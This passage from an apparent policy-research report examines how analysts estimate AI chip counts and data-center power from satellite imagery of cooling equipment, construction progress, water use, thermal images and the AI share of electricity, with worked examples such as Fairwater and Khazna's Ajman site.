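Epoch AI's estimates have fallen considerably since then. In November 2025, *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) still put each building at around a gigawatt, but described the figures as more speculative than Epoch AI's other estimates. *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now gives Building 1 an IT power of 369 MW. The page lists company disclosures, regulatory filings and satellite images among its evidence, but not the cooling model.

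Two outside figures are broadly consistent with the lower estimate. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* reports a capacity of 337.6 MW, and Lockwood links the site to a planned 450 MW data center. If 450 MW is facility power, it is close to the 443 MW that 369 MW of IT power would require at a peak PUE of 1.2.

Even if the 1.5 GW was facility power, it would have supported about 600,000 B200s at a peak PUE of 1.2, compared with about 177,000 for 369 MW of IT power. That error is well outside the factor of 1.4.

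The Fairwater result also helps explain the Omaha figures. Dividing 1.5 GW by 172 fans gives 8.7 MW per fan, assuming Epoch AI counted the same fans that Microsoft describes. If capacity rises with fan area, a 5.5-meter fan would remove about 7.1 MW, so 28 fans would remove about 199 MW and 14 fans about 99 MW. The published 210.5 MW is closer to the 28-fan figure, so it is probably the model's result for both Omaha buildings, with the mistake in the caption's tower count. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI has refined its models and does not specify whether the 1.5 GW was IT power or facility power.

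### Spare units and hot climates

Operators install more cooling than their equipment normally needs so the site can keep running during a repair or a heat wave. Masanet's example for a 100 MW data center uses a safety factor of 1.2 and allows for 10% losses in the power supply. Together, these make the cooling capacity about 1.3 times the IT power.

The margin can be much larger in small systems. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) models a 10 kW IT load with heat-rejection units that can each remove about 25 kW under their rated conditions, and describes oversizing as consistent with data center practice. The ratio of 2.5 partly reflects the size of the test equipment on which the model is based, and a ratio that large would be expensive at a site with hundreds of megawatts.

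A spare chiller looks the same from above as one in use. If a site needs 40 chillers and has 48, an analyst who counts them all will overestimate its IT power by 20%. Tuning the model to reference sites may correct for a typical number of spares, but it can't correct for an operator that keeps unusually many or few.

A site in the United Arab Emirates needs more cooling units than one in Wisconsin for the same IT power, because equipment that releases heat into the air works less well as the air gets hotter. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American data centers. If its reference values also come mostly from American sites, the model could overestimate power in hotter countries unless the analyst adjusts the operating point. Because spare units and hot weather both raise the estimate, a count of cooling equipment is more useful as an upper bound on power than as a lower bound.

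### Buildings without visible fans

Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its model because the cooling system is hard to analyze from above. Omitting these data centers leaves a serious gap in a national count, since each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips and Amazon is one of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips and racks use more power in the same space, but the existing buildings will remain in use.

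An analyst has to estimate these buildings' power from other evidence, such as floor area or backup generators, which are visible in rows at Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used machine learning to fill in missing power capacities from features that included floor area and climate, and found that capacity was highly correlated with floor area. But such a model is trained on data centers whose capacity is known, and many of those probably have ordinary servers, so it could badly underestimate the power of a new building full of AI racks.

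Masanet also describes data centers that release heat into a river or the sea, or use it to warm nearby buildings. These sites may have few or no fans. Such designs are less common than air-based systems, and their water withdrawals or heat sales may leave their own records.

### Warm-water cooling

Newer AI systems can use warmer cooling water, which changes the outdoor equipment a data center needs. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses classes set by ASHRAE, an engineering association, for the temperature of the water a building supplies to its cooling system. Class W17 (17 °C) represents conventional chilled water, and W45 (45 °C) represents warm-water designs.

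In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that its new Vera Rubin system could be cooled with water at 45 °C and that data centers would need no water chillers for it. Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* reports that he also said Vera Rubin uses twice the power of its predecessor, Grace Blackwell, with water at the same temperature. Shares in cooling companies fell after his comments. The Star's *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank Barclays thought the comments seemed "rather dramatic at first glance" but should not be taken lightly.

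The physics supports Huang's claim in most places. A dry cooler can cool water only to a few degrees above the outside air temperature. Using a rule of thumb of 5 °C for this gap, Masanet calculates that a dry cooler could supply water at 45 °C as long as the air was no hotter than 40 °C, which is true in most climates for most of the year. ASHRAE's *Integrated design principles* also describes cooling without chillers as feasible in many climates, with almost no water use.

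But chillers will probably not disappear. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026) argues that data centers still need them even if the chips do not. A site may have to run chillers on its hottest days, and some of its other equipment may need colder air or water. At Fairwater, Microsoft built what it calls the second-largest water-cooled chiller plant in the world, even though the site's GB200 servers belong to the Grace Blackwell generation, which Huang says already accepted water at 45 °C.

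Cooling with warm water doesn't reduce the heat that has to leave the building, so a site without chillers still needs a large outdoor cooling plant. It would have dry coolers instead of air-cooled chillers or cooling towers. Dry coolers can look like either, and confusing them could produce an error like the one at Fairwater.

Water temperature also changes how much heat each fan can remove. A dry cooler's capacity is roughly proportional to how much warmer the incoming water is than the outside air. On a 35 °C day, that difference is 20 °C for water entering at 55 °C but only 10 °C for water entering at 45 °C, so the same unit can remove about twice as much heat from the warmer water. If the water actually enters at 55 °C, an analyst who assumes 45 °C would estimate only about half the true IT power. Satellite images don't show which temperature the operator uses.

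A site without compressors uses less electricity for cooling, so more of its power can go to chips. ASHRAE gives a PUE of about 1.10 for integrated liquid-cooled facilities, compared with about 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs. For a 100 MW facility, lowering the peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 would raise the number of B200s it could power from 34,000 to 44,000. A site that keeps chillers for hot days would gain less, because its peak PUE includes the power they use.

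### What water records add

If a site cools by evaporating water, its water consumption gives another estimate of the heat it releases. Alston and colleagues calculate a data center's direct water consumption by multiplying its IT energy by its water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of water it consumes per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. An analyst can instead divide water consumption by WUE to get IT energy, but needs to know the site's cooling system and climate to choose a WUE.

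Google's data center in New Albany, Ohio, used 405 million gallons of water in 2024, according to Columbus Free Press' *Google's Columbus data center secrets exposed*. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If all the water had evaporated, it would have carried away about 1 TWh of heat, an average of 117 MW over the year.

An estimate of a site's power from its annual water use could be too high, because operators regularly drain some water from cooling towers to remove minerals, and drained water carries away much less heat than evaporated water. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the heat can leave without evaporation in cool weather. Annual water use also depends on how heavily the site used its equipment, so it gives little information about spare capacity.

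Many new AI sites evaporate little or no water. ITPro's *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water* describes an air-cooled site in Wilbarger County, Texas, where Google expects to use water only for needs such as kitchens, so an analyst could not estimate the site's power from its water bill. A closed system like Fairwater's needs water mainly when the operator first fills it. Masanet cites a rule of thumb of 3 to 10 gallons per ton of installed cooling for the chilled-water loop, so a record of the first filling could give the plant's cooling capacity to within a factor of about three.

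## Finding sites and dating them from satellite images

The cooling estimates above assume the analyst already knows that the building in the image is a data center. To count chips across a country, the analyst also needs a list of its data centers and the date each one opened. Satellite images work well for dating a known site, which takes a series of images of one place. They are much less useful for finding unknown sites, because that can mean searching the whole country for a building that looks like a warehouse.

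### Visible features and image resolution

Epoch AI identifies data centers by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. Warehouses and factories may have one of these, but the combination is distinctive. The Federation of American Scientists says the main hall is usually the largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof. If only trucks and loading areas line its edges, it is probably a warehouse. Backup generators are thin rectangles without fans, which distinguishes them from chillers.

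An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10 meters, which is enough to see cleared land and large new buildings. The Federation recommends 50 centimeters or finer for identifying equipment such as substations and generators. Images of 30 centimeters or finer are needed to count small fans.

Sharp images are expensive over large areas. The Federation gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, one set of images of the whole United Arab Emirates would cost about $1.25 million, and one of China about $144 million. An analyst can save money by using free images to find recently cleared land and buying sharp images only of that land. But this would miss data centers in existing buildings, such as xAI's Colossus, which occupies a former appliance factory.

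### How analysts find sites

Epoch AI usually searches for data centers by following leads from company announcements, news, social media posts and other databases. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times report. After reading that some were in Madison County, its researchers looked through satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

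The researchers find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. When images don't reveal a site, they use AI tools to search for permits and other documents that give its address.

The report about Madison County narrowed the search from a country to a county. The Federation doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers without a lead like that, because the buildings may look too generic. It describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, partly because it would need many training images and a way to exclude other industrial sites. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it knows of hold less than half of the world's AI compute. It warns that its database may be missing many data centers below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount.

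### The 10 MW limit

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program in 2025 that tries to recognize data centers automatically. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, a capacity they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

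The four missed sites were the only ones below 10 MW in the sample, so the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. The program might have recognized a 5 MW site if the test had included one. The perfect score above 10 MW is also weaker evidence if few sites were tested. With 20 sites, a program that misses 14% of data centers would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

Recognizing known data centers is also easier than finding unknown ones, because a search produces false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If a program checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to sort through, at least seven for every real site.

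Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis. They note that the analysis shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. They also note that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

A detection limit of 10 MW is fairly high for a national chip count. A facility of that size can run about 4,000 B200s at full load with a peak PUE of 1.2, so a hundred undiscovered facilities could hold about 400,000 chips.

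Amazon's sites without visible fans can far exceed the limit. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes one in Indiana with about 1 GW of IT power. An analyst would have to recognize it from its generators, its substation or its resemblance to other Amazon buildings.

### Why smaller sites blend in

Koopmanschap and Barten base their argument about smaller sites on cooling equipment. They estimate that a 10 MW facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore unusual.

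| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How common the equipment is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on small buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Found on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | On 43% of US commercial buildings |

At 1 MW, designs from equipment suppliers use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. Central chillers serve 19% of US commercial floor space, so one on a medium-sized building attracts no attention. At 0.1 MW, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. There are also more possible sites at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide, excluding server rooms in other kinds of buildings.

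Equipment changes less sharply with site size than the table suggests. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene uses air-cooled chillers at well over 100 MW per building, so the type of cooling doesn't always indicate a site's size. The amount of equipment relative to the building is probably a better clue, and it would become less useful more gradually as sites shrink.

### Following construction

Once an analyst has found a site, satellite images can show its construction progress. The Federation lists the visible stages as land clearing, laying out the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, and the installation of cooling and electrical equipment. The last stage is commissioning, when the operator tests the systems and puts them into service. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

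A single image can show several stages of construction. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site in New York State where three buildings and their cooling equipment appear complete. A fourth is still under construction but already has 17 cooling units on its roof, and a fifth is only a foundation outline. An analyst who counted all five buildings as open would greatly overstate the site's capacity. At a Portuguese site, Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* identifies black outlines that suggest two new buildings on adjacent land, as well as more land clearing to the east.

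Images taken during construction can also show features that the roof later hides. The Federation suggests that markings on the foundations could show how many rows of racks the operator plans to install. Combined with an assumed number of racks per row, that count would give an estimate of capacity that doesn't depend on cooling equipment.

The most useful dates for the chip count are when the cooling equipment appears and when the site shows signs of operation. Suppose an image from March shows a hall without chillers, one from May shows them in place, and one from August shows their fans turning. The hall probably began running between March and August. More frequent images would narrow that period.

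The date also helps identify the chips. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chip model a site uses, it combines the opening date with its estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. For example, it assumes B200s at a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025. An error of a few quarters in the opening date could lead an analyst to assume the wrong chip.

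Free satellite images can date the start of construction at many sites. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used Sentinel-2 to track an index of plant cover based on reflected red and near-infrared light. Nineteen sites had a detectable break in the index when construction began, between 2020 and 2025. Fourteen lost a substantial amount of vegetation, and the loss was confined to the site. This approach should work less well in deserts, which have little vegetation to lose. It also dates land clearing, which can come years before the first chips arrive.

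### The Ajman data center

The Federation used a series of images to check announcements about Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the site with 20 planned halls of 5 MW each. The earliest image, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Khazna had not yet announced the project, and an analyst could not have told from the image that the site would become a data center.

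Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the site's perimeter and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the start of a paved road.

Khazna's next claim fits the images less well. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. Khazna would have had to finish the foundations and put up all the steel in 18 days. Images taken after the announcement, on May 28 and June 10, are stronger evidence against the claim because they still show foundation work. The metal framework wasn't close to complete until around August 22, when part of the eastern end was still exposed. The Federation says Khazna may have meant something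 else by "steel structures".

The schedule changed too. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. In April 2025, it said the "initial project phase" would be complete in December 2026. That is 26 months after the first announcement, which is within the normal range for a data center. In November 2025, the roof was well advanced.

An analyst who trusted the original schedule could have added 100 MW to the country's total by the end of September 2025. That is enough for 34,000 to 48,000 B200s, depending on peak PUE and whether the 100 MW refers to facility or IT power. The images show that the correct addition at that date was almost certainly zero. They can't show whether each hall will have 5 MW of equipment once the building opens.

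### Signs that a site is running

A finished building may go months without chips or power, so an analyst also needs evidence that it is operating. One sign is that the cooling fans are turning. Many satellites record the different colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade is in a slightly different position in each color and leaves colored streaks.

A satellite image of Meta's site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, shows color streaks from moving fans on many of the cooling units, and cars parked at the building entrances. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats this as strong evidence that two buildings are operational and gives the site 133 MW of IT power. At Meta's site in Huntsville, Alabama, only a few fans have color streaks, construction equipment is still present and the land around the second building is unfinished. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* counts the site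 as 0 MW. A few moving fans could mean that the operator was testing the cooling system before installing servers.

Cooling towers can also release visible clouds of water vapor, especially in cool, damp weather. A tower without a cloud may still be running, and dry coolers don't produce clouds.

Parked cars alone are weak evidence that a data center is running. The Federation points out that they show only that staff are probably on site, and construction workers park there too. A data center may also be running while construction continues. At Colossus, an unpaved lot next to the running data center held what appeared to be mobile containers, probably for storage or building work.

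Drones can get closer than satellites. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* describes a drone flight on July 15, 2026, over a 100 MW building that Core Scientific was developing in Oklahoma. An industry database listed the building as under construction, with a startup date of July 31. SynMax concluded from the flight that the hall was already running, although its satellite monitoring had shown only small changes. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in emphasizing what satellites miss. Drones are much less useful abroad, because they need access to a country's airspace.

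### Thermal images

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation from surfaces, so they can show which equipment is warm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests they might reveal data centers in use, because chips that are constantly running and cooled may keep a building within a narrow temperature range all day. Testing this would require several images of the same site taken at different hours.

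The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), these images can show when a data center starts running, often days or weeks before an announcement, and which of its substations and cooling units are active. At this resolution, a 5.5-meter cooling fan covers about two pixels, so an analyst could probably see which groups of large cooling units are warm, but not examine the small fans on a chiller.

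SatVu's main public example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* dates the image to 2023, before the HotSat-1 satellite failed that December, and the space news outlet Payload also reports that HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed. The image was therefore about two years old when SatVu (2025) described it as showing "near-real-time activity". SatVu launched a replacement satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026.

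Estimating a data center's power use from a thermal image would be difficult. A roof of 10,000 square meters that is 5 °C warmer than its surroundings radiates only about 0.3 MW more than an equal area of those surroundings. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten assume, a building of that size could hold 50 MW of equipment. Nearly all of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor, which the camera barely detects. Sunlight, wind and roofing material also affect surface temperatures. An analyst might be able to calibrate the images against sites with known loads, but SatVu's article gives no megawatt estimates.

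There is little independent evidence that the method works. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes the claims about the image to the company. The Federation lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research, although it expects HotSat-2 to show useful detail. A convincing test would compare thermal images with metered power at several data centers, including some that are finished but idle. Until then, thermal images are better evidence that a site is running than of how much power it uses. They also can't distinguish AI chips from other hardware, since a bitcoin mine gives off the same kind of heat.

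### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI computing power, argued that satellite images have limited value for tracking its spread. According to the Federation, they thought the number of chips, their type and their power consumption were hard to determine from images. The Federation agrees that satellite images can't show chips or other equipment indoors, but says they can still provide an independent check on visible infrastructure and construction, and broad estimates of capacity.

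Heim and Pilz's objection holds for the number and type of chips, which analysts can only infer. It is weaker for power capacity, given the results of Epoch AI's cooling model, but a site's actual power consumption is still hard to determine from satellite images.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that governments should track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on site detection, because developers may be able to train a large model across many small sites. It estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes and below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. It still recommends monitoring data center construction alongside the chips.

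## Separating AI halls from ordinary computing

A megawatt of IT power can run AI chips, web servers, file storage or bitcoin mining machines, and a meter or cooling plant looks much the same in each case. The estimated chip count is proportional to the AI share, the fraction of IT power that feeds AI servers. An error in this share can change the estimate more than any plausible error in PUE or server overhead. A 100 MW facility with a peak PUE of 1.2 could run 40,000 B200s if AI used all of its IT power, 20,000 if AI used half, and none if the site was a bitcoin mine.

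An analyst can either classify buildings one at a time, mostly by their power per unit of floor area, or apply an average AI share to a whole country.

### Power per rack

AI racks use far more power than ordinary ones. For the 2026 Uptime Institute survey, Donnellan and colleagues asked operators for the most common power per rack in their data center. The answers averaged just over 11 kW, up from 9 kW in 2025, but much of this increase came from a few new sites with typical racks above 30 kW. Without the high-density sites, the average was 7.8 kW, and the most common answer was still 4 to 5 kW.

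Survey averages depend heavily on who responds. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* gives an average of 27 kW per rack for 2026, compared with 16 kW in 2025, citing a survey by the data center association AFCOM. The 2026 average probably mixes AI racks with ordinary ones. For an ordinary hall, 7.8 kW per rack is a better starting point.

A rack with four eight-chip H100 servers needs about 41 kW, and one with four eight-chip B200 servers needs about 57 kW. Operators can cool both with air, but the GB200 NVL72 rack, which needs about 132 kW, requires liquid cooling.

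According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. At four times the power of a GB200 rack, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator would draw about 530 kW.

### Why dense racks need liquid

The heat that air can remove from a rack depends on how much air passes through and how much it warms up:

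heat removed = air flow × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms. If it warms by 15 °C inside the rack, it carries away 18 kilojoules, so the rack needs a cubic meter of air per second for every 18 kW. An ordinary 7.8 kW rack needs 0.4 cubic meters per second, which is a gentle draft of 0.3 meters per second across the rack's front of about 1.3 square meters.

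Cooling a 57 kW rack requires air moving at 2.4 meters per second, which is still practical. A 132 kW rack would need 5.6 meters per second, and a 530 kW rack would need 22, the speed of a strong gale. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of air speed, so air cooling becomes impractical well below that speed. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so about 2 liters per second would cool the 132 kW rack.

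The liquid cooling is indoors, so it doesn't appear in satellite images. Pipes between the hall and the cooling plant may be visible during construction, but many air-cooled halls also use chilled water, so pipes are weak evidence of AI. A better sign is the capacity of the outdoor cooling equipment relative to the size of the building.

### Two halls of the same size

Suppose an ordinary hall and an AI hall each have 1,000 square meters of floor, including aisles. The ordinary hall holds 300 racks, but the AI hall holds only 150 because pumps, heat exchangers and heavier electrical equipment take up space. The table also includes an AI hall with air-cooled H100 servers. The rack numbers are round assumptions, and the last column uses a cooling overhead of 1.1.

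| Hall | Racks | IT power | AI chips | Cooling per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7.8 kW per rack | 300 | 2.3 MW | None | 2.6 kW |
| Air-cooled H100s, 41 kW per rack | 150 | 6.1 MW | 4,800 | 6.7 kW |
| GB200 NVL72, 132 kW per rack | 150 | 19.8 MW | 10,800 | 22 kW |

The GB200 hall has half as many racks as the ordinary hall but uses more than eight times as much power. If each outdoor chiller can remove 2 MW of heat, the ordinary hall needs two chillers and the GB200 hall needs eleven.

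A satellite image shows the area of the roof, and the cooling per square meter of roof depends on the number of floors. Three ordinary halls stacked vertically would have 7.7 kW per square meter, more than the single-story hall with air-cooled H100s. Offices and electrical rooms lower the figure. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten assume, an AI facility has only 5 kW of IT power per square meter of building.

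The marker works much better for GB200 halls. Even if the analyst overestimated cooling capacity by a factor of 1.4, the GB200 hall would still have about 16 kW per square meter, twice as much as the three-story ordinary building.

### Air-cooled AI and liquid-cooled science

Many AI chips run in air-cooled halls. Smith and colleagues found that H100s and H200s dominated GPU shipments in 2024. Their model assumes a five-year lifetime, so many of these chips could still be running in 2029. Eight-chip servers are also still on sale, and in the Berkeley laboratory's model, a quarter of the advanced GPUs shipped in 2026 go into them, while the rest go into systems like the NVL72. Some operators also put liquid-cooled racks into air-cooled halls, using a unit beside the rack to transfer the heat to the room's air.

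A larger gap is that an analyst who counted only sites with dense outdoor cooling would miss Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible cooling fans. That count could serve as a lower bound on the country's chips, but not as a best estimate.

Some sites without AI chips also use liquid cooling. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer is water-cooled and draws up to about 30 MW, but it runs entirely on ordinary processors. At that power, an analyst who mistook it for an AI site could add about 14,000 B200s to Japan's total. Part of the bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, uses immersion cooling, with the mining machines sitting in tanks of fluid. Their chips can do only the calculation that bitcoin requires, so none would count as AI chips.

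Other supercomputers are harder to classify. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 37,000 AMD accelerators and uses them mostly for scientific simulations. If a baseline declaration covers all accelerators above some performance level, Frontier's chips belong in it whatever they are calculating, but an AI share based on the type of work would leave them out.

Ordinary computing can also use high-power racks. Donnellan and colleagues found that 24% of operators had at least one rack of 30 kW or more, up from 19% in 2025. Business software such as databases was the most common reason for dense racks below 50 kW. Above 50 kW, scientific computing and AI training were the most common reasons, so a rack above 50 kW is much better evidence of AI than a 30 kW one.

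### Mixed campuses and converted mines

Bizo and Davis report that 13% of operators in the 2026 survey had at least one rack of 50 kW or more, but only 3% said such racks were the most common kind in their data center. Most data centers with very dense racks are therefore mixed, at least by number of sites. The mixed sites' share of power could be quite different, because a few huge campuses built for AI use much of it.

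Cloud companies have mixed AI with other work for years. Google researchers estimated that machine learning used 10 to 15% of the company's energy in the years before 2022, according to *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of more than 100 publications. The share is surely higher now, but counting all of Google's data centers as AI sites in those years would have been very misleading.

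For a mixed campus, an analyst can estimate a range of chip counts by classifying each building. Suppose the campus has four buildings with 50 MW of IT power each. One has the dense cooling of a GB200 hall, one is an old building with little cooling, and two could be either AI halls or ordinary computing. The campus could run about 24,000 B200s if only the first building serves AI, or about 72,000 if the two unclear buildings do too. Permits or the name of a tenant might show which figure is closer.

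Epoch AI reduces this problem by mostly limiting its database to data centers that opened in 2024 or later and counting only the AI chips at each site. This excludes many ordinary data centers, but also older halls refitted for AI.

Bitcoin mines are attractive to convert into AI data centers because they already have large grid connections. TeraWulf built its Lake Mariner site in New York State to mine bitcoin and later added buildings for AI, which it leases to Fluidstack. Core Scientific, another mining company, converted its mine in Denton, Texas, to host AI servers.

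Grid records may show little change when a cryptocurrency mine is converted to AI, since the site can keep the same connection. Satellite images are more useful because mining sheds usually lack the cooling plant and backup generators that AI customers want. New chillers and generators going up beside an old mine are good evidence of a conversion and help date it. The building may need work as well. A single AI rack can weigh more than a pickup truck, according to the IEA, and many sheds were not designed for that load.

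### Other large, steady loads

An analyst searching electricity records for AI sites would look for loads that are high and nearly constant. Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers with that pattern, including aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. Large hospitals and university campuses can also draw as much power as a small AI site.

Bitcoin mines are the most similar to AI halls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 mining sites in the United States with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW per site. The largest have up to 500 MW. Mistaking all of them for AI sites would add about 4.1 million B200s to the national estimate, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2.

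Size doesn't separate AI data centers from cryptocurrency mines. The IEA gives 10 to 25 MW as typical for a traditional data center and more than 100 MW for the largest AI sites, but many mines also exceed 100 MW. A site's response to electricity prices is a better clue. Miners often switch off their machines when electricity is expensive, while AI operators have more reason to keep running because their chips cost much more.

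Satellite images can rule out most of the industrial sites. A smelter has very long, narrow production halls and receives raw materials by rail or ship. Chip factories are harder to rule out because, like data centers, they have large cooling plants, backup generators and their own substations. A company name on a permit would usually show which one it is.

Cryptocurrency mining can also distort national and world totals. The research website Our World in Data compares two estimates of the world's data-center electricity use and finds that only one includes mining. The other, from the IEA, is 485 TWh for 2025. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, which explains almost two-thirds of the difference between the estimates. If an analyst calculated AI's share from the IEA's total and applied it to one that included mining, the chip count would be 31 to 41% too high.

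### Estimates of the AI share

Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of U.S. data-center electricity in 2030 (53 to 59% across their scenarios). The laboratory's 2024 edition put the share at 22% in 2023, according to Kamiya and Coroamă. Both figures cover the servers alone. With a PUE of 1.136, which the laboratory expects for AI facilities in 2030, AI servers and their cooling would use about 62% of data-center electricity that year.

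The IEA's worldwide share for 2025 can be worked out from its forecast. It expects data-center electricity to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. In a presentation for the agency, Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows consumption tripling at AI-optimized data centers and growing by 40% at conventional ones. If A is the AI figure for 2025 in TWh, then:

3 × A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

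This gives an A of about 169 TWh, or 35% of the total. The IEA's actual figure may be slightly lower because the growth rates are rounded. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie concludes from the same data that other data centers used more than twice as much electricity as AI-focused ones, which would put the AI share below a third. By 2030, the two groups are projected to use about the same amount.

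The market research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that AI servers used 95 of the 447 TWh consumed by data centers in 2025, or 21%, and will use 175 of 565 TWh in 2026, or 31%. Gartner counts the electricity for cooling and other infrastructure separately from that used by servers. Dividing this electricity between AI and ordinary servers in proportion to their own use raises the AI share to 33% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. This probably assigns too much cooling to AI servers, which are mostly in efficient hyperscale data centers. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7% of consumption in those data centers and over 30% in less efficient company-owned ones.

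At the low end, *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster* (Bizo, 2025) projected about 38 TWh for 2025, or 8% of the IEA's total. The projection covers only generative AI and is based on shipments of Nvidia GPUs, so it leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs. Even allowing for those limits, it looks too low. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would come to 158 to 210 TWh a year at an average use of 60 to 80%, although some of those chips were not yet running in 2025.

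The estimates used to differ even more. For 2023, Kamiya and Coroamă list figures ranging from 12 TWh (Goldman Sachs) to 195 TWh (Gartner). Gartner's newer figure for 2025 is half its old figure for 2023, even though AI use grew rapidly in between. Kamiya and Coroamă point out that some researchers count only Nvidia's GPUs, others count all accelerators, and some include ordinary processors that run AI models. The Berkeley laboratory includes AI servers without accelerators, so a chip count based on its estimate would be somewhat too high even if the electricity figure were perfect.

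Agreement between these estimates is also weaker evidence than it appears. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA's 2025 model extended the Berkeley laboratory's method to the whole world, so the two would share many of the same errors. Both start from equipment shipments, and the estimate by de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, starts from the production of AI hardware. A chip count based on one of these shares would therefore be partly circular, as would one based on the American electricity total. Classifying the country's own buildings avoids this circularity.

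### How the share changes a national count

As calculated earlier, Ireland's data-center electricity for 2025 could run 384,000 B200s at full load if all of it went to AI. The table applies different AI shares to that electricity. The worldwide shares were not calculated for Ireland, where many data centers opened before the AI boom.

| AI share | Where it comes from | B200s at full load |
|---|---|---|
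| 8% | Bizo's projection as a share of the IEA's world total, 2025 | 31,000 |
| 21% | Gartner, AI servers alone, worldwide, 2025 | 100,000 |
| 35% | IEA, AI-focused data centers, worldwide, 2025 | 135,000 |
| 48% | All growth in Ireland's load since 2021 | 183,000 |

The highest count is about six times the lowest. Without Bizo's projection, which is probably too low, the highest is less than twice the lowest.

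The second row needs a different calculation from the others. Gartner's 21% already excludes cooling, storage and networking, so the analyst should divide that share of the power by server power alone, 1.83 kW per chip. Deducting the overheads again would give 81,000 chips instead of 100,000.

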